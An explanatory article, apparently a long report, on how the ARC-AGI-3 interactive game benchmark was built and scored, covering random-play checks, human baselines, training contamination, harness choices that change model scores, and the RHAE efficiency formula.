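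Each cell of the 64-by-64 grid has one of 16 colours. A game may use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so an agent can think for as long as it likes. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In one public game, ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to transform it until it matches another. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of several objects until they reach the right heights.

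The games assume only *core knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology for basic expectations about the world that people have from early in life. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, players may need to know that:

- objects persist, move and collide
- shapes can be symmetrical, connected or inside one another
- things can fall, gain momentum and bounce
- some things act on purpose.

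Developers could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game's official name is a four-character code, so that it gives no clue about how to play.

These rules keep prior knowledge from helping a model, but it can still mislead the model. Kamradt says that early models often mistook the game for Battleship or Pac-Man and could not correct the mistake.

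#### Testing whether games are different

A large collection of games is less useful if many of them are the same puzzle in different colours. The foundation's test for this compares the lengths of computer programs that solve the games. Let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths of separate programs that solve games A and B, and L(A, B) the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if

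L(A, B) ≤ ½ · (L(A) + L(B)).

Suppose each of two games has a 200-line solver. If a joint program that solves both is also 200 lines long, the second game adds nothing new. But if the solvers share 150 lines and each has 50 of its own, the joint program needs 250 lines, so the games pass the test.

This makes the test lenient. A program that solves both games normally has to be at least as long as one that solves the harder game alone. It can be half the combined length of the two separate solvers only if those solvers are about equally long and almost identical. The test therefore catches only near-copies, and developers still have to judge whether two games are different enough.

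The foundation wanted the difficulty within a game to come from combining ideas. Each game has at least six levels and several mechanics. The first level is easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Developers avoided games with a single mechanic that simply became larger or harder.

#### Keeping random play from winning

The foundation released three games as a preview in July 2025 and held a competition for agents that could play them, scoring the entries on three more games it had kept private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) admits that random search could beat some of the preview games without any reasoning. The winning agent, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing, then learned where clicking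 worked and concentrated there. It completed 18 levels in the competition in 255,964 actions. The four entries that completed the most levels all used some form of guided random search, while no entry that used a language model completed more than five levels.

This failure is easy to see in the trajectories, which contain long runs of useless moves followed by an occasional lucky win. A tester who looked only at completed levels could mistake such a win for learning.

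For the full benchmark, the foundation ran random players for up to a million steps on each game and checked that they never completed a level beyond the first. A fast engine matters here, since a million steps take about 17 minutes at 1,000 frames a second, if each step needs one frame. Another program mapped each level as a network, with a point for every state it found and an arrow for every action between states. It used this map to calculate, or at least put limits on, the chance that random play would win. The foundation accepted a level only if that chance was at most 1 in 10,000, but relaxed this limit for opening levels. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

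Search can still beat a level that passes this check. If an agent wins a fraction q of its tries, its chance of winning at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. For example, an agent that wins 1 in 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of winning at least once in 10,000 tries. A search that learns which buttons work will need fewer tries than a blind one. The designers therefore also limit the number of actions and use the scoring formula to give less credit for wasteful play.

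#### Testing the games on people

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions or practice. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two players completed every level. Developers studied recordings of the failures to see where players got stuck, and could then revise and retest the game.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. If a fraction p of the public can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it is

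1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

A game that half the public can finish passes 99% of the time, one that a fifth can finish passes 62%, and one that a tenth can finish passes 26%. Some very hard games could therefore have passed, although six or more people solved many of the games.

Testers made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and 135 games made it into the benchmark. The 486 testers were each paid $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. At that rate, the attempts cost roughly $37,000 to $45,000, excluding bonuses and the developers' pay. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one run of GPT-6 Astra on 55 games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings.

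#### Public and private games

The 135 games form three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 *semi-private* games to test commercial models over the internet, so there is a small risk that the games will leak through the companies' servers. It keeps the other 55 fully private for its competition, where entrants submit their code and the foundation runs it.

The public games are easier than the private ones, and the foundation deliberately gave the two sets different mechanics, so a high score on the public set is weak evidence of performance on the private set. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Ying, Truong and colleagues instead published 10% of their rebuilt games, a sample with a similar range of difficulty to the full collection. This lets outsiders see more accurately what the test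 measures, but it also gives developers better examples to imitate.

### Training on lookalike games

The foundation separated its sets so sharply because it believes models had learned to exploit its earlier benchmarks. Models receive the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. In its reasoning, the model still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

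This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen the private tasks, because it could have learned the colour code from the public ones.

A model can gain an advantage on private tasks without seeing any of them. Its developers can have a model invent and solve thousands of puzzles similar to the public tasks, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. They can repeat this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, some of the practice puzzles will resemble the private tasks too, leaving the model less to work out during the test.

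The foundation thinks this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. The colour code can't confirm this, since it shows only that the model had been exposed to ARC data in some form. The foundation's 2025 competition offers a clearer example of the method. The winning team, from NVIDIA, reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model of 4 billion parameters, using generated puzzles and extra training during the test. The result doesn't show how much each contributed.

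Private games with unfamiliar mechanics should make this kind of practice less useful. The foundation also tests only models on general sale, and Kamradt says it asks the makers whether they trained the models on ARC. Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, expected only a completely new kind of AI system to master the benchmark. But the best models' scores rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September, and ARC Prize's results list GPT-6.2 at 100% in November.

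We cannot tell from the scores how much of that rise came from a general ability to learn and how much from practice on similar games. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on the rules of each game and, in its highest-scoring set-up, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This shows that it worked out a great deal while playing, but practice on similar games could have made it better at doing so. A tester could investigate by giving the same model new games in a different format. If the skill came from narrow practice, it should carry over poorly.

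The Game Boy results do not show that success on ARC-AGI-3 fails to carry over to Game Boy games. Ashok and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-3's games as relatively simple and point out that the best model they tested completed only 49.3% of 500 short tasks in Game Boy games. But that model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was not one of the models that had mastered ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguishes the very best models from one another, but it is still useful for evaluating others. In autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

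### Variety or a single skill

Measuring general ability requires a wide variety of games, so that an agent cannot do well through one skill alone and its developers cannot easily prepare it for every game. A game that demands one skill and little else is better for diagnosis, because a loss then has fewer possible causes.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as isolating abstract reasoning by leaving out cultural knowledge, and as combining novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Leaving out cultural knowledge rules out some explanations for a loss, but an agent that gets stuck on the fourth level may still have misread the grid, inferred a wrong rule, pursued the wrong goal or planned badly. These causes would be easier to tell apart in single-mechanic games, which the developers avoided.

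Text adventures mix skills in the same way. Cui and colleagues note that an agent that fails to reach a room may have planned a bad route or tried to walk between rooms that aren't connected. They therefore added a much simpler game, based on "Simon says", in which the player receives a list of actions at the start and has to repeat them in order. Any mistake restarts the game. Models' scores on this game had a correlation of 0.83 with their scores on the other games. An agent that fails the simple game probably has a basic problem with following instructions over many steps. A pass is much less informative, because the models that scored no more than 13.4% on the human-written adventures had all passed.

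The results for rebuilt games are similarly ambiguous. Ying, Truong and colleagues labelled each game with the abilities it requires and found that models came close to human scores mostly on games that relied heavily on one ability. The models' scores fell as the number of abilities rose. The researchers conclude that models have trouble combining abilities. They may be right, but a game that requires more abilities also has more ways to fail, so scores would fall even if models had no trouble combining them.

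Generated games are especially useful here because a tester can change one setting at a time. The harder cooking games, however, have both more rooms and more ingredients. The number of ingredients is therefore a *confound*, a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could explain the same result. If a model succeeds with one room and one ingredient but fails with 12 rooms and three ingredients, the cause could be navigation or the longer recipe. Testing the model on a game with 12 rooms and one ingredient, and on another with one room and three ingredients, would help separate the two causes.

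The same approach works for handmade games, although each new version takes more effort to build. A tester can rank agents on the full, varied collection, then pick a level that many of them lose and make copies of it, each with one mechanic removed.

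## Setting what the agent can see, remember and use

After choosing the games, testers need a harness, and their choice of harness can change the same model's score by as much as 80 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, explains that a harness builds the *context* (everything the model receives before it responds), passes on the model's actions and decides when the attempt ends. A mistake in any of these jobs can look like a weakness of the model.

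The ARC Prize Foundation started with a deliberately bare harness for ARC-AGI-3. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The harness sends each frame as text and provides no code tools.

### Text or images

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, started from the official result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on the 25 public games. They replaced the text grids with images, then added one feature after another:

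| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33% |
| Images instead of text | 47.32% |
| Higher action and time limits | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.82% |
| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05% |
| Every past frame stored, so that the model can look at it again | 94.10% |
| Exact pixel colours on request | 99.00% |

Switching from text grids to images raised the score from 13% to 47% in the bare harness, which suggests that the model had trouble reading the text grids. But when Han and colleagues put text grids back into the full harness, the score stayed about the same.

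At least two things could explain this. The tools for inspecting old frames may make up for what the model misses in the text. Images may also leave more room in memory for earlier turns, because a frame takes about 308 tokens as an image and about 4,000 as text. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that a tester who stopped after the first comparison could have spent months improving the model's reading of grids when a different change would have worked as well.

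The gains in the other rows also depend on the features already in place, so storing past frames might have added more or less than 24 points if Han and colleagues had made that change first.

The harness enlarges each frame to 512 pixels a side. Scores changed little at 256 pixels but fell at 128.

### How much history to keep

The official harness drops the oldest messages when the conversation passes 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit, and a single action can return several. The human reference for the public games is 17,135 actions over 183 levels, or about 94 actions per level. At that pace, an agent would no longer have the first messages from a typical level by the time it was halfway through. It might then repeat an experiment or break a rule it had already discovered, and a tester could conclude that the model can't learn.

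The harm from losing history depends on whether the agent can get the information back. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with short artificial tasks. The agent sees a fact, does some routine work and then must choose the fact from ten options. In some versions, it can look the fact up again. With the full history, a small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, answered correctly in all 200 episodes of each version. When the harness dropped old turns, the model still got all 200 right if it could look the fact up, but only 15 of 200 if it couldn't.

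The failure in the second case is unsurprising because the harness had deleted the answer. The first case is more useful because the same deletion did not reduce accuracy. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can reread the current board without using an action, but rediscovering a rule takes extra actions, and a clue from an earlier level may be impossible to recover.

Lencevicius then repeated the test with Claude Haiku 5.5, which also failed when it couldn't recover the fact. But it never chose an option, whereas gpt-6-luna nearly always guessed. A tester reading the logs might diagnose careless reasoning in gpt-6-luna and excessive caution in Claude Haiku 5.5, although both had lost the same fact for the same reason.

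Adding a sentence to the prompt that invited gpt-6-luna to keep notes helped only a little, raising its success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and it used the fact correctly in all of those episodes, so its main problem was failing to write the fact down.

Dropping old turns made gpt-6-luna 2.9 to 4.0 times as expensive to run as keeping the full history, even though the shortened history used fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for text that repeats the start of the previous request, and deleting the oldest turns changes that start.

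A harness can also replace old turns with a summary, which is called *compaction*. A summary may leave out something important, but keeping the complete history isn't always better. In *AstroMemBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate spacecraft, an agent that summarised its history at 128,000 tokens scored 3.5 points higher than one that kept everything in a 262,000-token window.

### OpenAI's two settings

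GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* but scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's replays prompted Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI to look for the reason, and they describe their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

In the replays, the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before their visible replies, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the model began to lose access to its past moves too.

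Both losses can be mistaken for weaknesses of the model. An agent that cannot see its earlier plan may start a new one every turn, which looks like inconsistent planning. An agent that cannot see its earlier experiments may repeat them, which looks like a failure to learn from experience.

Bigio and Sanders rebuilt the harness with OpenAI's Responses API. They turned on compaction and a setting that keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, both of which OpenAI also uses in its own products. They set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, which they consider similar because the grids use about one token per character.

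GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. The average human tester scored an estimated 48%. The model also completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had previously got past the first.

OpenAI published scores with neither setting and with both, but not with each one alone. Bigio and Sanders say that keeping the reasoning made the model faster and its strategies more coherent, and that compaction raised the score further. Without separate scores, a reader can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from each setting, or whether the effect of one depended on the other.

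The result also led to a faulty comparison between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the public games and Claude Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Han and colleagues calculate that Claude Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games in the official harness, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored with both settings on.

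### The standard harness and the provider adapter

By September 2026, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the minimal one, in which the model decides what to carry forward in its visible notes. The *Provider Adapter* uses the memory features that each company has built for its own models. For GPT-6 Astra, that means keeping the private reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize tested the model on the 55 semi-private games with both harnesses, at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

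| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

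In the table, the effect of effort depends on whether the agent uses the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter. Across effort levels, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness but stay between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. A tester who tried only one setup would conclude that effort matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which one they used. This is partly because scores with the adapter are so close to 100% that extra effort can't raise them much.

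The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences, such as the one between 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max, may be due to chance.

In the bottom row, effort is set to "none", so the model should produce little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. The adapter still added 61.5 points, and compaction may account for much of that gain. The lack of private reasoning might also explain why the model did better with no effort than with low effort in the Standard harness. A model that can't think privately has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. These explanations are guesses from the pattern of scores, and a tester would have to switch on each feature separately to check them.

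*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that news reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%. The harness made a big difference, but the article's title goes too far. With similar memory settings in OpenAI's experiment, Sol reached only 38.3%, although that was on the public games.

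### Separating summaries, notes and reasoning

Lencevicius tried to find out which parts of the adapter matter by changing them one at a time. The experiment used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The first row below is close to the Standard harness, and the last is the Provider Adapter:

| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Harness returns earlier reasoning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
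| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and returning the model's earlier reasoning raised it by more than that. Notes and retained reasoning may partly replace each other, since both carry forward what the model has worked out, but Lencevicius did not test them together.

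Most of these numbers are weakly supported, because each comes from a single counted run per game and Lencevicius chose games where the adapter was already known to help. Two runs of one game with the same harness scored 58% and 18%. In another case, retained reasoning closes 57% of the gap, but it would close only 35% if an earlier run were counted instead of the one that replaced it. The benefit of summaries is better supported, because the score rose in all four games.

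Writing the summaries could also end a run. The harness allowed 8,192 tokens for each summary, and the model's reasoning sometimes used them all, leaving the summary empty. After four empty replies in a row, the run ended. One run stopped this way after the agent had completed five of six levels, which on a scoreboard would look as if the model couldn't solve the last level.

### Code tools and larger agent systems

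A harness can also let the model write and run programs. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In the harness from Duke University, the model writes Python code to search its own history for what it needs. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

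The paper concludes from these results that models have no trouble perceiving the frames, because they can win with the right harness. But a model that can run code can also use it to read the grid, so the win on TR87 doesn't show that the model could read the grid unaided. The paper also concludes that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Yet neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the Duke harness did carry over to one unseen game, TR87. The zeros on BP35 show only that the harness didn't remove the cause of failure there, not what that cause was.

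*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the Duke team, isolates the effect of one feature more cleanly. A coding agent received a complete log of its observations, actions and results, which it could search with code. The comparison agent had the same coding tools and could write its own notes, but had no such log. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points for each of three models, and 18.0 on average. The log also raised NetHack scores to up to 2.2 times the comparison agent's, so its benefit is not limited to ARC-AGI-3.

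Some harnesses tell the agent much more than others about how to play. Fox and colleagues' prompt is about 30 lines long, while a rival harness uses about 600 lines to instruct the model to build and update a simulator of the game. When a prompt contains more of the strategy, the score reflects more of the prompt writer's skill.

Code tools also change which skills a win demonstrates. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG, the model wrote separate programs to find paths through a maze, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. Writing those programs is a different skill from planning a long route without help. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no way to run code.

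NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that AVO, its system for long-running agents, had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from a "30% model baseline" to 100%. AVO stores what the agent has learned, and a supervisor redirects the agent when it gets stuck. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions, using only text grids as input.

The 30% is a poor baseline because it comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested the model at high effort on the semi-private games rather than the public ones. The official harness scored 40.68% on the public games, so the gap on matching games is about 59 points instead of 70. NVIDIA warns that the difference does not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning effort and much of the set-up also changed. Han and colleagues' harness reached 100% on the same games with the same model, so a perfect score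 did not require AVO's particular design.

Han and colleagues also note that the models they used came out after the public games, so the games may have been in the training data. The same is true of AVO's result with Claude Opus 5.

### Limits, errors and hints

The rules for ending a game can also hide an agent's abilities. ARC-AGI-3 stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline of actions on a level. The foundation's paper describes the effect on scores as negligible because a level's credit falls with the square of the number of actions, so a level finished at the limit would earn only 4%.

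That is true of the level itself, but an agent stopped there also cannot play the later levels, which count for more. Suppose a game has six levels weighted 1 to 6, and an agent matches the baseline on every level except level 2, where it needs six times the baseline. It would score about 91% without the limit and 5% with it. Such cases may be rare, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by only 4 points when Han and colleagues raised the action and time limits.

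Time limits can penalise an agent for a slow server. Both of Lencevicius's runs of the game FT09 with the Standard harness hit their 12-hour limit, and a typical model call in them took about three minutes. Connection errors can also penalise an agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares harnesses on computer tasks. In 25 of one model's 62 runs with one harness, errors in the provider's connection cut off turns, and the benchmark scored those runs as failures.

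The same paper describes a model that ran an image-editing program in a way that left the program waiting forever for input. One harness had no time limit on commands, so the model received no sign that anything was wrong, and its run could easily be misread as a failure to recover from a mistake. The other harness stopped the stuck command and reported the problem, and the model went on to finish the task.

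A harness can also misread the model's choice of action. According to the ARC-AGI-3 prompt, the game will execute the last action named in the reply. If a harness applies this rule literally, a model that writes "I'll go left, because last time I went right" will go right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* also accepts actions in a fixed data format and retries when a reply breaks that format, which makes such misreadings less likely.

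The instructions also affect what a failure means. GPT-5, for example, got much further in the Center for AI Safety's text adventures with the official hints than without them. Bigio and Sanders point out that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't tell models how it scores them. An agent that wastes actions may be unable to play efficiently, or it may not know that it should. Rerunning the agent with one extra sentence about the scoring would help distinguish these explanations.

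### A shared harness or each product's own

ARC Prize's main argument for a shared, minimal harness is that it makes models comparable. If every model receives the same information in the same form, a difference in score is easier to attribute to the models. The foundation also wants to measure general intelligence, and it says a specially designed harness adds its designers' intelligence. Its human testers solved the games without preparation or tools, and it believes a future general AI should be able to do the same. It expects the best general ideas from harness research to become part of the models themselves, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

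OpenAI objects that the shared harness runs its models differently from how its own products do. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and recommends that evaluators keep that reasoning and use compaction. The same harness can therefore suit some models better than others. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which models underuse many of its harness's features because they weren't trained to use them.

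Human testers had no code tools, which is a reason to withhold them from models. But people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while a model in the Standard harness keeps only what it wrote in its reply, which is a reason to let models retain more of their earlier reasoning.

Using each company's own settings also has drawbacks. If one company's summaries are better than another's, its model will score higher for that reason alone. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models only within the same harness, and harnesses only with the same model. Provider adapters make such comparisons difficult because each one is built for its own company's models. They can also make failures harder to diagnose. For example, ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that GPT-6 Astra's adapter preserves, so when the agent makes a mistake, a tester can't check whether it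 had remembered the relevant fact.

In July, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize's later decision to publish both results is sensible because the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models when each must manage its memory through the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model can play with the memory features its maker provides. The Provider Adapter result is usually more relevant to someone choosing a product, if the product uses the same settings.

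Running both also helps diagnose failures. If an agent fails in the Standard harness but succeeds with the adapter, the model can solve the game, and the tester should look first at what the agent lost between turns. If it fails in both, poor memory may still be the cause, but the tester has more reason to look for other causes.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can interpret a score only if they know the conditions behind it. A report should therefore state:

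- the exact model, its reasoning effort and the dates of the runs
- which games it played, and whether the harness's designers had seen them
- the full prompt, any hints, and the form and size of the observations
- what the harness carries from turn to turn, and when it drops or summarises old material
- which tools the agent could use
- the limits on actions, time and money, and how many runs reached them
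- how the tester handled connection errors, invalid replies and repeated runs
- the number of runs, whether the score is an average or the best result, and the total cost.

Even within one benchmark, an agent's score can depend on which set of games it plays. The foundation describes the public games as easier than the private ones in its April paper, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored higher on the public games in the official harness, so a reader can't safely convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

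The number of runs also affects the score. Fox and colleagues' highest result, 97.4% with Claude Fable 5, is the better of two runs, whereas ARC Prize reports one run. An agent that plays inconsistently tends to score higher when the better of two runs counts, even if its average performance stays the same.

ARC Prize already publishes its code, labels the harness, declares any tools and releases replays. But its policy limits semi-private runs to $10,000, and every GPT-6 Astra run in the table cost more than that. A report should therefore give the conditions of the actual run, even when a general policy exists.

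## Scoring play against a human baseline

After choosing the games and the harness, a tester has to decide what counts as playing well. ARC-AGI-3 compares an agent's moves with those of people who were also new to the game. Several other common scoring methods can rank the same agents differently.

### Common ways to score a game

| Score | What raises it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Finishing the game | How close a losing agent came, and how many moves a winner needed |
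| Progress | Getting through more levels or checkpoints | Wasted moves, and how hard the remaining levels are |
| In-game points | Whatever the game's designers chose to reward | Whether the agent is getting any closer to finishing |
| Action efficiency | Finishing in few moves | Thinking time, computation and money |
| Head-to-head rating | Beating the other players | How good those players are, and why the agent lost |

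Completion is easy to interpret, but it can't distinguish between agents that all lose. Measuring progress can show which of them got further, although an agent that reaches nine of ten checkpoints may be one move from the end or completely stuck.

In-game points have a different scale in every game. For the rebuilt App Store and Steam games, Han and colleagues follow the collection's own protocol and rescale each score so that the median person gets 100. This makes games comparable, but a plain average can still be misleading. An agent that scores 1,000 in one game and 0 in nine others averages 100, the same as an agent that matches the median person in all ten.

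A rating uses a player's past wins and losses to predict future results. In the Elo system used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76. The rating depends only on results, so a player who loses by blundering once in a winning position drops as many points as one who was losing from the start.

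### How ARC-AGI-3 calculates its score

ARC-AGI-3 combines completion and action efficiency in a score called *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE). According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the idea comes from a robot navigation measure that credits a robot for reaching its goal by a short path. An action is a move that the agent sends to the game. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that restarting a level does count, so restarting after a failed try lowers the score.

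The calculation starts with a single level. If the human baseline is h actions and the agent finishes in a actions, its score for the level is

s = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An unfinished level scores 0. An agent that needs twice the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Without the squaring, twice the baseline would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous. ARC Prize (2026) added the squaring to its scoring software on 9 March, the same month it launched the benchmark.

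The revised version of the foundation's paper prints this formula differently, limiting h/a to 1.15 before squaring it. That would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The text is correct, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score itself to 1.15, and Han and colleagues describe the official scorer in the same way. The mistake probably arose because the launch version used a limit of 1, which gives the same result whether it is applied before or after squaring. An agent earns the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, but would need to use about 13% fewer under the printed formula.

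The next step combines the levels of a game. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because early levels are easy and an agent may win them by luck. For a game with n levels, the weighted average is

E = (1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

Scoring each level separately prevents long levels from dominating a game's score. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five, so a total for the whole game would mostly reflect level 6.

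The game score also has a ceiling, which is the weighted share of levels the agent completed:

C = (sum of the weights of completed levels) / (1 + 2 + … + n).

The game score is the smaller of E and C. An agent that finishes only the first four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it uses. If it earns the maximum on those four levels and then finishes level 5 with 19% more actions than the baseline, it still scores 100%. *Witness* (2026), which uses the same formula for its own puzzles, notes that unusually efficient play on one level can make up for slow play on another, but never for an unsolved level.

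The benchmark score is the plain average over all games, so a game with ten levels counts as much as one with six.

### A stuck agent and a slow agent

Suppose a game has five levels, and the human baseline is 100 actions on each. Agent A matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3 and never passes level 4. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Agent B finishes every level but needs 158 actions each time. It earns (100/158)² = 0.40 on every level, so its score is also 40%.

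| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 40% | 40% |
| Levels completed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Weighted share completed, C | 40% | 100% |
| Median ratio of agent to human actions on completed levels | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Total actions | 800 | 790 |
| Points lost to unfinished levels | 60 | 0 |
| Points lost to extra actions | 0 | 60 |

The number of completed levels is enough to tell these two agents apart. The last two rows also show how much unfinished levels lower the score (100% − C) and how much extra actions lower it (C minus the score).

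Total actions don't help here. ARC-AGI-3 stops Agent A on level 4 after 500 actions, five times the human baseline, which brings its total to 800. Han and colleagues use total actions to distinguish runs with the same score, but that comparison is reliable only if both runs completed the same levels.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports these extra figures for a real agent. The agent scored 59.4% on the public games, which by itself could result from slow play or frequent failure. It completed 143 of the 183 levels, with a median ratio of 0.77, so it was faster than the human baseline on a typical completed level. This result looks more like Agent A than Agent B, although the agent was slower than the baseline on about a third of the levels it completed.

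Testers without human data can still report completion separately from efficiency. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) scores an agent's play in mazes with a similar formula, but replaces the human baseline with 70% of each maze's step limit. The 70% is a practical choice, so the efficiency score does not show whether the agent plays as efficiently as a person. The paper also lists how many mazes the agent solved.

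### Collecting the human baseline

A human baseline for learning a new game has to come from people who have never played it. For the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation had data from people playing online. According to *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, the foundation couldn't be sure that a player's first recorded game was their first, because some people might have played anonymously before logging in. It therefore decided to run a controlled study for the full benchmark.

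The study took place in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Staff asked players to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Players had one attempt at each game. They could restart the current level but not return to a completed one. The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort.

Players earned a bonus for each game they solved but nothing for using fewer actions. Some restarted a solved level to improve their efficiency, but most had little reason to be careful with their moves, which may make the baseline easier for an agent to beat.

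The baseline also comes only from people who completed the level. In the results that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. An average member of the public would get stuck in many games and so would score below 100%.

#### From second-best player to upper median

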